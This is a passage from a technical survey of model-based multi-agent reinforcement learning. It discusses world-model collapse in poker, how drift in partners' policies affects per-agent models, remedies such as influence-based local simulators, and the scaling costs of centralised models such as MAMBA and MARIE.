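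These results provide only limited evidence about recovering hidden states. In the main experiments, Holeček and Lisý replaced each player's raw observations with a ready-made summary of everything that player knew. Under collective observability, the two players' summaries together identify the full history, so the recurrent state needed to store little. Holeček and Lisý also repeated the five-card Goofspiel experiment with raw observations and found very similar performance. That is the best evidence here that the memory works, but it comes from one small game without chance events.

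### When training favours ignoring the cards

In the fifth game, Leduc poker, NashDreamer with its default settings did worse than the same method without a model. The game's six cards are a jack, a queen and a king in each of two suits. Each player gets a private card, and a public card appears before the second round of betting. The model often dealt private cards ambiguously, generating an observation that was partly one card and partly another.

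The cause lies in the training loss. DreamerV3 and NashDreamer penalise the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the dynamics predictor's estimate. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The loss includes it twice, once with weight 1 to train the predictor to match the encoder, and once with weight 0.1 to train the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

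An accurate model cannot avoid this penalty when the shuffle is fair. If there are K equally likely deals, the best predictor gives each one probability 1/K, while the encoder identifies the actual deal from the observations. The divergence is then ln K, and the total penalty is 1.1 × ln K. A model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the deal, but it will then predict observations and rewards less accurately.

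Holeček and Lisý construct a case in which ignoring the outcome gives the lower loss. A chance event has 101 equally likely outcomes, and each shifts one observation and the final reward by some amount between 0 and 1 (on the scale the loss uses). Compare two models:

- An accurate model distinguishes all 101 outcomes and predicts everything correctly. Its expected loss is 1.1 × ln 101 ≈ 5.08.
- A collapsed model uses the same code for every outcome, so its divergence is zero. It always predicts the middle of the range, which costs at most 0.25 for the observation and about 0.69 for the reward. Its loss is at most 0.94.

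More data wouldn't help, because the collapsed model has the lower expected loss. The argument also applies to a single agent using DreamerV3. Holeček and Lisý think the collapse does little harm in games such as Minecraft or Atari, where randomness tends to have few outcomes or little strategic effect. It matters when chance has many distinct outcomes that determine who wins.

Collapse can also bring back the dependence on policies that the joint inputs were supposed to remove. Suppose the model receives every action and observation, but its state after the deal doesn't record player 1's card. If player 1 then raises, the best prediction of who wins depends on which cards player 1 tends to raise with. If player 1 raises only with kings, a raise implies a king. Once player 1 learns to bluff, a raise no longer implies a king, so the best prediction from the same state changes.

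The obvious remedy is to stop pulling the encoder towards the predictor. Holeček and Lisý tried reducing the weights and also removing that pull completely. The table gives approximate values for three versions:

| Version | Weight on encoder | Weight on predictor | Divergence at the private deal (accurate model: 3.40) | Divergence at the public card (accurate model: 1.39) | Predicted probability at chance events that matches no real outcome |
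|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 43% |
| Reduced weights | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 7% |
| No pull on encoder | 0 | 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.4 | 63% |

The default version scored less than half of what an accurate model would at the private deal. Removing the pull fixed this, and the encoder then distinguished all 30 possible deals, but nothing kept its codes predictable any more. Holeček and Lisý attribute the new failure to representation drift, in which the encoder keeps changing which codes it uses, faster than the predictor can learn them. In imagined games, the predictor produced many codes that corresponded to no real card. This version had the worst policies late in training.

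The reduced weights worked best, bringing performance close to that of plain RNaD with replayed games. Even then, the model sometimes dealt the same card to both players. The predictor samples the two parts of the model's code independently, so it can't rule out an impossible pair. The separate observation networks in the echo example failed for the same reason.

Representation drift differs from the drift of a per-agent model because the rules of poker and the correct predictions stay the same while the model's internal code for them changes. Holeček and Lisý still advise against saving the model's internal states in a replay buffer, because those states would have a different meaning in a later version of the network.

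Five-card Goofspiel is a useful check on this explanation because it has no chance events after the start. In that game, the model's errors in observations, legal actions and game endings all fell to zero or close to it. The reward was the slowest to learn and settled only in the last third of training.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also builds a state from joint histories, but for cooperative teams that learn from a fixed dataset. A recurrent network compresses the joint observations and joint actions so far into an inferred state ŝ of 64 numbers. One model then predicts the next inferred state and the reward, and a separate observation model predicts each agent's next observation. MARCO divides its models similarly, but uses the central state instead of ŝ. The method is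 Bayesian because it treats the models' parameters as uncertain, and it approximates that uncertainty with an ensemble.

Stationarity matters more when the data are fixed. The dataset records the behaviour of past policies, while the agents that train inside the model keep learning. If the model depends on those past policies, no new data will correct it as the agents change, whereas online learning would correct it at least slowly.

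Coverage matters more too. Xiong and colleagues derive a limit on regret, the gap in return between the best possible policy and the one learned inside the model:

regret ≤ 2R√(1 − exp(−C × I/(1 − γ))).

R is the largest possible difference in return. I is the average KL divergence between the true environment and the learned model, over situations in the dataset. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which either of the two policies visits a situation more often than it appears in the dataset. With γ = 0.99 and I = 0.00001, the limit is about 0.2R if C = 10 and 0.62R if C = 100. At C = 1,000, the limit exceeds R, so it doesn't rule out any possible difference in return.

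The proof assumes that ŝ already contains everything in the joint history that matters for the future. Xiong and colleagues say that their recurrent network doesn't guarantee this. The theorem therefore covers errors in predicting from the state, but not the kind of failure that NashDreamer had in Leduc poker.

The design also assumes that the next inferred state and the next observations are independent, given the current inferred state and the joint action. This assumption is reasonable when the next step is almost certain, but not when it involves chance. If a coin toss decides whether a lamp comes on, the model could draw "on" for the state and "off" for what the agents see, and the two would conflict half the time. MARCO avoids this by generating observations from the new state.

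Xiong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, each with two or three agents controlling different joints. They compared it with other methods, including MOMA-PPO, on four datasets per robot, and no method received the central state. Over 5 seeds, it had the highest average return in 8 of the 12 settings and the second highest in the other 4. On data from random behaviour with the hopping robot, it scored 31.2, compared with 17.0 for MOMA-PPO.

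This is hard to attribute to the memory, because in these tasks the agents' observations together reproduce the full observation from the original single-agent version. A model without memory therefore receives nearly all the information required for prediction. The two methods also use different policy learners and handle uncertain predictions differently. Like MAMBPO's experiments, these don't show how well the model would perform when predictions depend on information that no agent currently observes.

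### When joint observations reveal enough

Theoretical results describe more generally which environments a team can learn without ever seeing the state. In the worst case, even a single agent needs exponentially many samples, because the observations may contain almost no information about the state. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) identified a large class of single-agent problems, called weakly revealing, that avoid this difficulty. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022) extended the idea to several agents in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*. Their games include Dec-POMDPs, the special case where all agents share one reward.

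The weakly revealing condition uses a matrix in which each column gives the probabilities of the joint observations in one hidden state. The game is weakly revealing if the matrix's smallest singular value is at least some α > 0. This means that if two probability distributions over hidden states differ by a distance d, the resulting distributions over joint observations differ by at least αd. No single observation has to identify the state, as long as different distributions over states produce different distributions over joint observations.

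In the tiger problem, α = 0.85² − 0.15² = 0.7 while both agents listen. If each agent heard the correct side only 55% of the time, α would be 0.1. At 50%, it would be zero, and no amount of listening would help.

Only the *joint* observations have to meet the condition, so one agent may see nothing useful if its teammates see enough. Liu and colleagues prove that an algorithm can then find an approximate equilibrium, using a number of episodes polynomial in the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations, the episode length and 1/α. The algorithm keeps every model whose likelihood is close to the best, and acts on the most optimistic of them. For a team, an equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can improve the result by changing its policy alone. Although the proof limits how much data the algorithm needs, the algorithm takes too long to run on large problems to be practical.

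The delayed lamp fails the one-step condition, because a dark lamp with a flash pending looks the same as one without. It meets a second version of the condition, which uses several consecutive observations. Two are enough here, since a pending flash shows up at the next step. Longer delays raise the bound on the number of episodes. If m consecutive observations are necessary, the bound includes a power of Aᵐ, where A is the number of joint actions. Two agents with two actions each have four joint actions, so a delay that requires m = 10 introduces a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Liu and colleagues note that exponential growth with m is unavoidable in general.

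*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) discusses single-agent problems in which a window of recent steps is almost as good as the full history. These problems are "γ-observable", a condition similar to weakly revealing (this γ is not the discount factor). An agent that starts from a wrong belief and updates it on recent observations soon arrives at nearly the right one. What the policies did before the window therefore has little effect on the belief, so a model that uses the window should be almost stationary. The required window length grows at most in proportion to 1/γ⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor. In the tiger problem, γ is 0.7 with the usual hearing and 0.1 with the poor hearing, so the guaranteed window is about 2,400 times longer in the second case. This is a worst-case bound, and a much shorter window might be enough.

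A model can also predict the logged data well without having learned the right rules. In *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) study when a good fit does imply the right transition and observation probabilities, up to a harmless renaming of the hidden states. One condition is that the data-collection policy tries every action in every situation with at least some minimum probability. Part of their error bound is inversely proportional to that minimum. Their analysis covers a single agent. The condition poses a difficulty for a team treated as one agent, because the minimum then applies to joint actions, and some of these may be very rare, like the double press in the fuse example.

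Liu and colleagues also construct two-player zero-sum games with α = 1 in which a learner that sees only its own observations and actions can need exponentially many episodes to play well, even though the opponent plays a fixed policy that the learner already knows. If the learner can watch a replay after each game, with both players' observations and actions, its average shortfall against the best guaranteed result shrinks steadily, at a rate governed by a polynomial. It doesn't need to know the opponent's policy, which cancels as in the joint-history proof. The difference arises because one player's records can contain too little information about the hidden state. Drift can't explain it, since the opponent in the hard games never changes.

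## Can agents that learn their own models cope with changing partners?

Agents that learn their own models can often cope with changing partners if those partners change slowly or have little effect on what each agent has to predict. This matters because joint records aren't always available. For example, robots without a communication channel may have only their own sensors to learn from.

### The case for a model that lags

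Niedziółka-Domański (2026), in *A Case for Decentralized Model-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the delay before an agent's own model reflects a partner's new policy can be an advantage. If the agent consults this model before acting, the partner's change doesn't fully affect its choices until the model has learned it, so the agent's policy should change more gradually.

In this method, each agent trains a network on its own stored experience to predict the next state and reward for each possible action. A second network estimates V, the expected return from a state. For each action, the agent adds the predicted reward to γ times the value of the predicted next state, then picks the action with the highest total. Occasionally it acts at random to explore. The model predicts only one step ahead because errors would build up over longer predictions. The agents don't train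 on imagined rollouts, so they learn V only from real steps.

Niedziółka-Domański tested the method on cooperative navigation, the landmark-covering task from MAMBPO's experiments, and compared it with two model-free methods. The first, independent deep Q-networks (DQN), is a neural-network version of independent Q-learning. The second, MADDPG, is a centralised-training method in which each agent's critic takes all agents' observations and actions as inputs.

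| Agents | Training episodes | Independent DQN | Per-agent model compared with MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200,000 | No improvement | Better |
| 4 | 1 million | Failed to solve the task | Comparable |
| 8 | 300,000 | Not tested | Comparable, though both might have improved with more training |

An earlier study, *An environment model in multi-agent reinforcement learning with decentralized training* (Niedziółka-Domański and Bylina, 2024), compared a similar method with DQN for different numbers of agents. With one agent, both methods reached about the same performance, but DQN reached it much faster. With three, the model-based method ended with better performance. With four and six, DQN made no progress while the model-based method improved. The model helped only when there were partners, as one would expect if it reduces the effects of non-stationarity. But adding agents also makes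 the task harder in other ways, with more landmarks to cover and more chances to collide.

### How strong is this evidence?

Neither paper gives the number of runs or random seeds. Each plots a single smoothed curve per method, so the lead over MADDPG with three agents could be due to chance.

The task also favours per-agent models, because every agent sees all the positions. A partner moves only a short way in one step, so even an outdated model can predict the next positions fairly well. Niedziółka-Domański also tried a version with memory on a pursuit task in which agents see only their surroundings. Its rewards rose slightly, but the test included no other method for comparison.

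MADDPG has no environment model, so matching it doesn't show that a per-agent model is as good as a centralised one. Neither study measured the model's error or how quickly the policies changed. Niedziółka-Domański acknowledges that the claim about stability needs such measurements.

Some details of the method also make the explanation less certain. In the 2024 study, the buffer held only the last 1,000 steps, about 31 episodes out of as many as 150,000, so the model probably didn't lag far behind the partners' changes. V learns from every new step, so those changes also reach the policy without passing through the model. DQN instead learns its values from stored experience, which could account for some of the gap between the two methods.

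### Steadier can also mean more wrong

Luo, Jiang and Lu (2023) state the argument mathematically and test it more directly in *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization*. In their method, MDPO, each agent has a model with two parts. One part predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's observation o, its action and a variable z, which stands for everything the agent can't see, including its partners' actions. The other part, ψ(z|o), gives the probability of each z given o. When the partners learn, only ψ should have to change.

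Luo and colleagues prove that if the learned ψ moves a fraction α of the way towards the true ψ after each round of data collection, the learned ψ's largest change between rounds is smaller than the true ψ's. This gives a tighter limit on how much the agent's experience can shift between rounds.

In the lamp example, let α be 0.2 and let the switcher's pressing rate jump from 0.1 to 0.9. After one update, the model's estimate rises only to 0.26, a change of 0.16 instead of 0.8. The estimate is still 0.64 too low, and it doesn't pass 0.5 until the fourth update. The averaging that keeps the model steady causes this error. A second theorem accounts for the error with an upper bound on the gap between imagined and real returns, which grows with the change in the true ψ.

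To reduce the error, MDPO keeps the versions of ψ from the last few rounds and trains another network to extrapolate from them. The model then predicts where the partners are heading. Luo and colleagues compared MDPO with model-free methods that train each agent separately, over five seeds. On two tasks from a football simulator, the teams scored in these percentages of attempts:

| Task | Model-free | MDPO without extrapolation | MDPO |
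|---|---|---|---|
| Run and pass | 48 | 53 | 57 |
| Three attackers against one defender and a keeper | 27 | 30 | 36 |

MDPO without extrapolation also beat the model-free baseline in cooperative navigation with four agents, which supports Niedziółka-Domański's result. But on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents, it did about as well as the baseline, and sometimes worse. Luo and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the joints affect one another. The full method, with extrapolation, still did better on those robots. A lagging model seems to help when agents interact loosely, but its errors can cancel the benefit when they interact strongly.

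### How far can the model drift?

If an agent sees the whole state, there is a simple limit on how quickly its correct predictions can change. For two probability distributions, let D be the L1 distance: the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outcomes in common. For any state s and own action aⁱ,

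D(Pⁱ_new, Pⁱ_old) ≤ Σ D(πʲ_new, πʲ_old), summed over all agents j other than i.

In words, the change in agent i's transition function is at most the sum of the changes in its partners' policies at that state.

The proof starts from the marginalisation formula, in which Pⁱ is an average of the environment's fixed probabilities, weighted by the partners' joint policy. If the weights change by a total of D, the average can't change by more than D. The joint policy is a product of individual policies. Replacing one partner's old policy with its new one changes this product by at most the change in that partner's policy, so replacing them all in turn changes it by at most the sum of the individual changes.

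Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) sum policy changes over agents in the same way in the proofs of *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, using total variation distance, which is half of D.

Suppose an agent has three partners, and each partner's policy changes by 0.02 per update. After ten updates, the predictions the agent should make have changed by at most 3 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.6 in L1 distance. A model that was perfect at the start and hasn't learned since is therefore off by at most 0.6, and its probability for any single event is off by at most 0.3.

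The true change can come close to this limit. Suppose three switchers share a lamp that flips if at least one of them presses. Each starts by never pressing and raises its probability of pressing by 0.01 per update. Its probability of not pressing falls by the same amount, so its policy changes by 0.02 per update. After ten updates, the lamp flips with probability 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, an L1 change of 0.54. The limit covers the worst case, and weak interactions cause much less drift. If each press worked only one time in ten, the change would be about 0.06.

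Even small drift can matter over a long horizon. With γ = 0.9 and a maximum return of 10, the simulation lemma allows a value error of up to 2.7 for an L1 error of 0.06. For an L1 error of 0.6, the lemma gives no useful limit.

### Why hidden information can make drift worse

The limit holds the state fixed, so it leaves out how the partners' policies affect what an agent should infer about hidden information.

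In the tiger problem, that effect alone lowered agent 1's chance of hearing the tiger on the left again from 0.72 to 0.52, an L1 change of about 0.39. The fixed-state formula would give 0, because both partners were certain to listen at that step.

When an event is rare, a small change in a partner's policy can greatly change what an agent should predict after it. Suppose an agent hears a click that either of two partners could have made. Partner A's click makes a lamp flash at the next step, while partner B's click does nothing. If each partner clicks on 1% of steps, the chance of a flash after a click is about 50%. If B starts to click on 3% of steps, that chance falls to about 25%, so a change of 2 percentage points in B's policy changes the correct prediction by about 25 points.

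The longer an agent's history, the more past observations it may have to reinterpret when its partners change. Slow learning by the partners is therefore less reassuring in a Dec-POMDP than in a task where every agent sees the state.

### What the remedies change

Some remedies make the model's correct predictions independent of the partners' policies, while others keep the dependence and help the model adapt as those policies change.

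| Remedy | Dependence on the partners' current policies | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on recent data | Tracked | Enough new data |
| Learn in turns | Held constant within a turn, tracked between turns | Agreement on whose turn it is |
| Assume the partners act optimally | Removed | A shared reward and a deterministic environment |
| Add the partners' actions to the inputs | Removed if the inputs also include the state | Access to those actions |
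| Learn a model of the partners' policies | Tracked, separately from the environment's rules | The same access, plus recent data |
| Use a local simulator with an influence predictor | Removed from the simulator, tracked by the predictor | Limited contact between each agent's region and the rest |

### Retraining on recent data

The simplest remedy is to discard old data and fit the model to recent steps, but it is hard to choose how many to keep. Suppose the switcher's pressing rate is near 0.5 and rises by 0.0001 per step, and the watcher estimates it from the last m steps. The typical sampling error is about 0.5/√m. The estimate also lags the current rate by about 0.0001 × m/2, because it reflects the average rate over the window.

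| Steps kept | Sampling error | Error from lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.050 |
| 2,000 | 0.011 | 0.100 |

The best choice here is about 400 steps, which gives a combined error of about 0.03. Longer training doesn't reduce that error while the switcher keeps changing at this rate.

An alternative is to keep the old data but weight it, which is called importance sampling. The basic form weights each stored transition by the probability of the partners' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability under their old ones. Papoudakis and colleagues describe an application of importance sampling to independent Q-learning that significantly improved results on a StarCraft task.

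In the lamp example, if the pressing rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9, each old press has weight 9 and each old non-press has weight 1/9. If 9,000 old transitions include 900 presses, the weighted counts are 8,100 presses and 900 non-presses, which gives the current rate of 0.9.

To calculate these weights, the agent has to know what its partners did and how likely they were to do it. If it has that information, it can also add the partners' actions to the model's inputs, so it doesn't have to recalculate the weights whenever a partner changes.

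### Learning in turns

Agents can also take turns to learn, as in the planning method JESP, so that each has fixed partners during its turn. *MA2QL* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to independent Q-learning with almost no other changes. All the agents act in the environment, but only one updates its Q-values at a time.

If each agent gets close enough to its best response during its turn, the process ends in a Nash equilibrium, as JESP does, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. This may still fall short of the best joint policy, because an improvement might require two agents to change at once.

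MA2QL has no environment model, but its schedule of alternating turns would work with one if the model used only data from the current turn, because earlier transitions involve different partner policies. *MA2QL* raises the same issue for replay buffers, since its deep-learning version follows the theory exactly only if the buffer contains no data from earlier turns.

Taking turns slows learning. If four agents each need 10,000 steps to fit a model and improve their policies, one full round takes 40,000 steps, and the agents may need many rounds. They also have to coordinate their turns, which Niedziółka-Domański considers a drawback for agents that are supposed to be fully independent.

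### Assuming that partners will act well

An agent can avoid tracking its partners' current behaviour by predicting what would happen if they responded optimally. Pritz and Leung build on a method of this kind called I2Q. Its target is the transition function

P*(s'|s,aⁱ) = P(s'|s,aⁱ,π*⁻ⁱ(s,aⁱ)),

where π*⁻ⁱ gives the partners' best response to the state and to agent i's action. This target depends on the environment and the team's reward, so it stays the same while the partners learn.

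The agent can learn the target without seeing its partners' actions:

1. It learns a value for moving from each state s to each next state s'. In a deterministic environment, if s' has ever followed s, some joint action always produces it. Experience with poor partners is therefore still valid evidence of what is possible.
2. It trains a transition function f(s,aⁱ) to predict a next state that has a high value and is also close to the states that actually followed s and aⁱ.
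3. It uses these predictions to learn the values of its own actions.

Suppose a box moves only if two robots push it together, and one of them currently pushes 10% of the time. With an ordinary per-agent model, the other robot would predict that its pushes move the box 10% of the time. The optimistic model predicts that the box will move, which becomes true once the partner learns to push.

This reasoning fails if outcomes depend partly on chance. If a gust of wind occasionally moved the box, the model could predict that a good partner can reliably move it. When several joint plans are equally good, the agents also need a way to choose the same one. To handle hidden states, Pritz and Leung combine the method with their pre-trained belief model, which learns from true states, so the full system still needs some central information.

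### Adding the partners' actions, or a model of their policies

If an agent can observe the state and its partners' actions, it can use both as inputs to its model. The model is then centralised in the sense used here, even if every agent trains its own copy. The agent still needs its partners' actions during an imagined rollout. MARCO can run the partners' actual policies because it trains all the agents together. An agent that trains separately has to query its partners or predict what they would do.

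Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind MARCO, combine these options in AORPO. Each agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the joint action, and a separate model of each partner's policy. The agent fits the dynamics model to all its data but fits the partner models to only the latest samples. In the lamp example, the watcher would learn what a press does from both old and new data, and how often the switcher presses from recent data only.

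Only the partner models go out of date, and AORPO limits how long it relies on each of them. If the longest rollout has k steps and the model of partner j has error εʲ, the agent uses that model for

nʲ = k × (smallest partner-model error)/εʲ

steps, rounded down. With k = 10 and errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, it uses the three models for 10, 5 and 2 steps. For the rest of the rollout, it sends the imagined state to the real partner and asks what that partner would do.

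Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested AORPO on three cooperative tasks with two or three agents. It matched the final performance of model-free methods, including MADDPG, with fewer interactions. The paper reports five random seeds in a figure caption but ten in an appendix.

They also compared three ways of generating the partners' actions in cooperative navigation. Querying the real partners at every step required more communication to reach the same performance. Using only the learned partner models made the rollouts less accurate and could lower performance. The third, adaptive scheme avoided both problems.

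Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that agents learned more efficiently when they used the learned partner models first and asked their real partners later. This went against the researchers' error analysis, in which fewer errors should build up if the agent asks its real partners first. They suggest that real partners are more useful late in a rollout, when the imagined state may be unlike any the partner models were trained on.

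These experiments don't include a version that leaves out the partners' actions, so they don't measure how much those inputs help. AORPO also assumes that every agent can see the state, but Niedziółka-Domański and Bylina point out that this isn't always possible. If the state is hidden, a partner acts on a history that the agent can't see, and the agent's prediction of that partner can change when a third agent learns. The dynamics model can also drift, for the same reason that a joint-observation model can.

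### Local simulators and outside influence

An agent often needs to know only a small part of what its partners are doing. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) give the example of a waiter, who may need to know when the food will be ready but not how the cook prepares it. They use this idea to build a smaller model for one agent, an approach called influence-based abstraction.

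The model divides the world into three parts. The local state x contains what directly affects the agent's observations and rewards. The influence sources u are the outside variables that directly affect x. Everything else can affect x only through u. If l is the history of local states and the agent's own actions, then

P(x'|l,aⁱ) = Σ P(x'|x,u,aⁱ) × I(u|l), summed over u.

The first factor contains the local rules, which are fixed. The second, the influence distribution I, contains all the effects of the partners' policies. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling prove that an agent can use this smaller model to find an exact best response to its partners, assuming that the partners' policies are fixed and the full model is known. The result is theoretical, and calculating I exactly is usually too hard in large problems.

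*Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022) presents DIALS, a method that gives each agent a hand-built simulator of its own region and a neural network that predicts how the rest of the system affects that region. At a traffic junction, for example, the predictor estimates whether a car will enter from each of four lanes. There are 16 possible combinations, whether the city has 4 junctions or 100.

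Training repeats three steps:

1. Run all the agents' current policies in a simulator of the whole system and record the local histories and influence sources.
2. Train each agent's influence predictor on these records.
3. Train all the agents in parallel for a fixed number of steps, each in its own local simulator.

During the third step, the partners' learning doesn't affect the agent's simulator, so the agent practises in a stationary environment. However, its predictions of outside influence become increasingly outdated.

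Suau and colleagues tested DIALS on traffic control and on a warehouse task in which robots collect items from shelves they share with their neighbours. They used 4, 25, 49 and 100 agents, with 10 random seeds for each size except the largest, which had 5. Agents that trained together in the full simulator often got stuck with poor policies, while those in DIALS learned more steadily and performed better. Agents performed poorly when the influence predictors were untrained, so they needed reasonable predictions of their surroundings.

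Suau and colleagues also varied how often the predictors were retrained during 4 million training steps with 25 agents. In the traffic task, the predictors had to be updated at least every million steps. In the warehouse, training them once at the start was enough, and retraining every 100,000 steps made the agents perform worse. By the end, the predictors trained once were highly inaccurate, but the policies learned with them were as good as those learned with predictors updated every 500,000 or 1 million steps.

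This is better evidence for the benefits of lag than the navigation results, because Suau and colleagues changed the retraining interval directly and measured the predictors' loss. But the evidence comes from a model whose local rules are correct by design. An ordinary per-agent model mixes the environment's rules with the partners' behaviour, so outdated data can distort both.

An outdated predictor does no harm if it doesn't change which action is best. Suau and colleagues show that if two influence distributions differ by at most ξ in average L1 distance, the resulting values with H steps left differ by at most R × H(H + 1)/2 × ξ, where R is the largest possible reward. With H = 10, R = 1 and ξ = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.55. If the best action's value always exceeds the alternatives' by more than 1.1, twice that bound, both distributions lead to the same optimal policy.

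Local simulators also made training much faster. Training 100 traffic agents took less than 6 hours, compared with an estimated 10 days or more in the full simulator. Updating the predictors required 80,000 samples from the full simulator for traffic and 10,000 for the warehouse, while training the agents took 4 million steps.

DIALS suits systems such as road networks, where regions affect each other through a few known variables. It would be harder to apply to a robot whose joints all move one another. Someone must also build the local simulators and identify the influence sources in advance. The agents can then train separately, but the data for their influence predictors still come from a simulation of the whole system.

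## What does centralisation cost as the number of agents grows?

Each new agent adds inputs to a learned centralised model, which makes the model larger and harder to fit. This happens because the model, unlike DIALS, has no hand-picked list of the outside variables that matter.

### What grows, and how fast

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, so the polynomial sample bound for the adapted R-MAX helps little with large teams.

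A neural network can encode each agent's choice among five actions as a one and four zeros, so ten agents add only 50 inputs, and the network doesn't need a separate entry for each joint action. The joint observation also grows in proportion to the number of agents, so if each agent observes 80 numbers, ten agents observe 800. The network can also generalise across joint actions. In StarCraft, for example, an enemy unit loses health roughly equal to the total damage from its attackers, so a network that has learned what each attack does can predict the effect of many combinations that never occurred in its data.

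This works when effects combine simply. When they don't, as in the fuse example, the data must include the combination itself. Suppose ten agents each choose uniformly among five actions for 10,000 steps. Any particular choice of actions by k particular agents then occurs on one step in 5ᵏ:

| Agents whose actions interact | Combinations to learn | Expected examples of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,000 |
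| 2 | 1,125 | 400 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 787,500 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.001 |

So 10,000 steps are more than enough if outcomes depend on pairs of agents, but far too few if they depend on all ten at once. Trained agents also take some actions very rarely, so even some pairs of actions can be missing from their data.

*Models as Agents* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argues that exponential growth makes it infeasible to learn an accurate global model. The table suggests that this claim is too strong. If ten warehouse robots only ever collide in pairs, for example, most of their 9,765,625 joint actions give the model no new information.

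The amount of computation also grows. *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents MARIE, whose model is a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models. At each step, it represents each agent's observation with 16 tokens and its action with one more. A Transformer compares the tokens in a sequence with one another, so computation grows with the square of the sequence's length. A single sequence for ten agents over eight steps would have 10 × 17 × 8 = 1,360 tokens and about 1.85 million pairs to compare. MARIE instead uses a separate sequence for each agent, with one extra token per step to carry information about the team. The ten sequences have 18 × 8 = 144 tokens each and about 207,000 pairs in total, about a ninth as many.

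Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared MARIE with a centralised variant that puts the whole team into one sequence, on StarCraft maps with two to seven agents. The variant had at least four times as many parameters and took more than twice as long to run. With two agents it learned about as well as MARIE, but with more than three it learned much less from the same number of steps, because it had to predict the whole team's observations in one long sequence. Drift can't explain the difference, since both versions receive every agent's actions.

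### Records that have to line up

A centralised model needs a record of what every agent observed and did at the same time step, but separate robots usually keep separate logs.

Suppose each robot's log loses 2% of its steps at random. With ten robots, all the logs have an entry for 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of steps. The problem is much worse for models with memory, because they need unbroken sequences. One robot's log is complete for 67% of 20-step sequences, while all ten logs are complete for less than 2% of them.

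Complete logs can also be misaligned in time. In the lamp example, suppose the switcher's log runs one step late, so the combined record pairs each change in the lamp with the switcher's previous action. If the switcher presses at random with probability q, its previous action gives no information about the current one. The best prediction is again that the lamp flips with probability q, so the model drifts as q changes, even though its inputs supposedly include the joint action.

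### Models that communicate while the agents act

Several designs split the model into local parts, one per agent, and a joint part that passes information between them. *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Egorov and Shpilman, 2022) presents MAMBA, in which each agent has a memory and a latent state, a short code for what it has just observed. At every step, an attention block (a network that weighs its inputs by relevance) combines all the agents' latent states and actions into one summary per agent, which updates that agent's memory. Every prediction therefore uses the other agents' actions. Because each memory is built from all the agents' latent states and actions, it can in principle hold the joint history, which is enough for a stationary model.

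The agents need the same exchange when they act, and Egorov and Shpilman assume that they can also observe one another's actions. A latent state consists of 32 symbols with 32 possible values each, so a message takes 160 bits and a hundred agents would send only 16,000 bits per step. The dependence on a working channel is a bigger problem than the bandwidth. *MABL* (Venugopal, Milani and colleagues, 2024) lists delays, bottlenecks and communication failures among the drawbacks. Each agent's computation also grows with the square of the number of messages, unless the agents share intermediate results or listen only to their neighbours.

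MAMBA draws each agent's next latent state separately, which can make the agents' imagined views inconsistent, as in the echo example. Predicting the states in sequence would avoid this, but Egorov and Shpilman considered it too slow, so they added a training term that ties each agent's latent state to its own last action. This makes that state depend less on the other agents. Removing the term hurt learning considerably in a test with five agents.

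MAMBA had the highest win rate on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps when compared with six model-free methods, with three runs per map. Its win rate was lower with large teams. It won 80% of games with eight Marines after 100,000 steps, 27% with 25 Marines after 200,000, and 1% with 27 Marines against 30 after 500,000. Larger battles may simply be harder, though, and the model-free methods did worse on these maps too.

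Results on Flatland, a simulated railway where each agent drives a train, show more clearly how MAMBA scales. The baseline was adapted from the winning reinforcement-learning entry in a 2020 Flatland competition. It is model-free and also lets neighbouring trains communicate. With five trains, MAMBA needed far fewer steps to learn than the baseline. With ten, its advantage was smaller, and with 15 it learned more slowly than the baseline but reached a similar result by 1.5 million steps. Egorov and Shpilman suspect that the larger problem needs a more expressive model and more data.

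Communication also spreads mistakes, because one agent's wrong predicted observation becomes an input to every other agent's model at the next step. *Models as Agents* introduces MAG, which builds on MAMBA to limit this. At each imagined step, MAG generates several possible continuations under the agents' current policies, uses a separate network to estimate the total prediction error of each, and keeps the first step of the one with the lowest estimate. Wu and colleagues bound the gap between real and imagined returns using errors summed over the whole rollout, so a slightly worse prediction now can be worthwhile if it avoids larger errors later.

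MAG learned faster than MAMBA and three model-free methods on eight StarCraft maps, over five seeds. On one map, its estimated error was slightly higher than MAMBA's for the first two steps and lower after that. But MAG chooses its rollouts using the same network that produced these estimates, so low values partly result from that selection. Choosing predictable continuations could also make some chance events too rare in the imagined data. When Venugopal and colleagues ran both methods on nine tasks, MAG had the higher average on only four.

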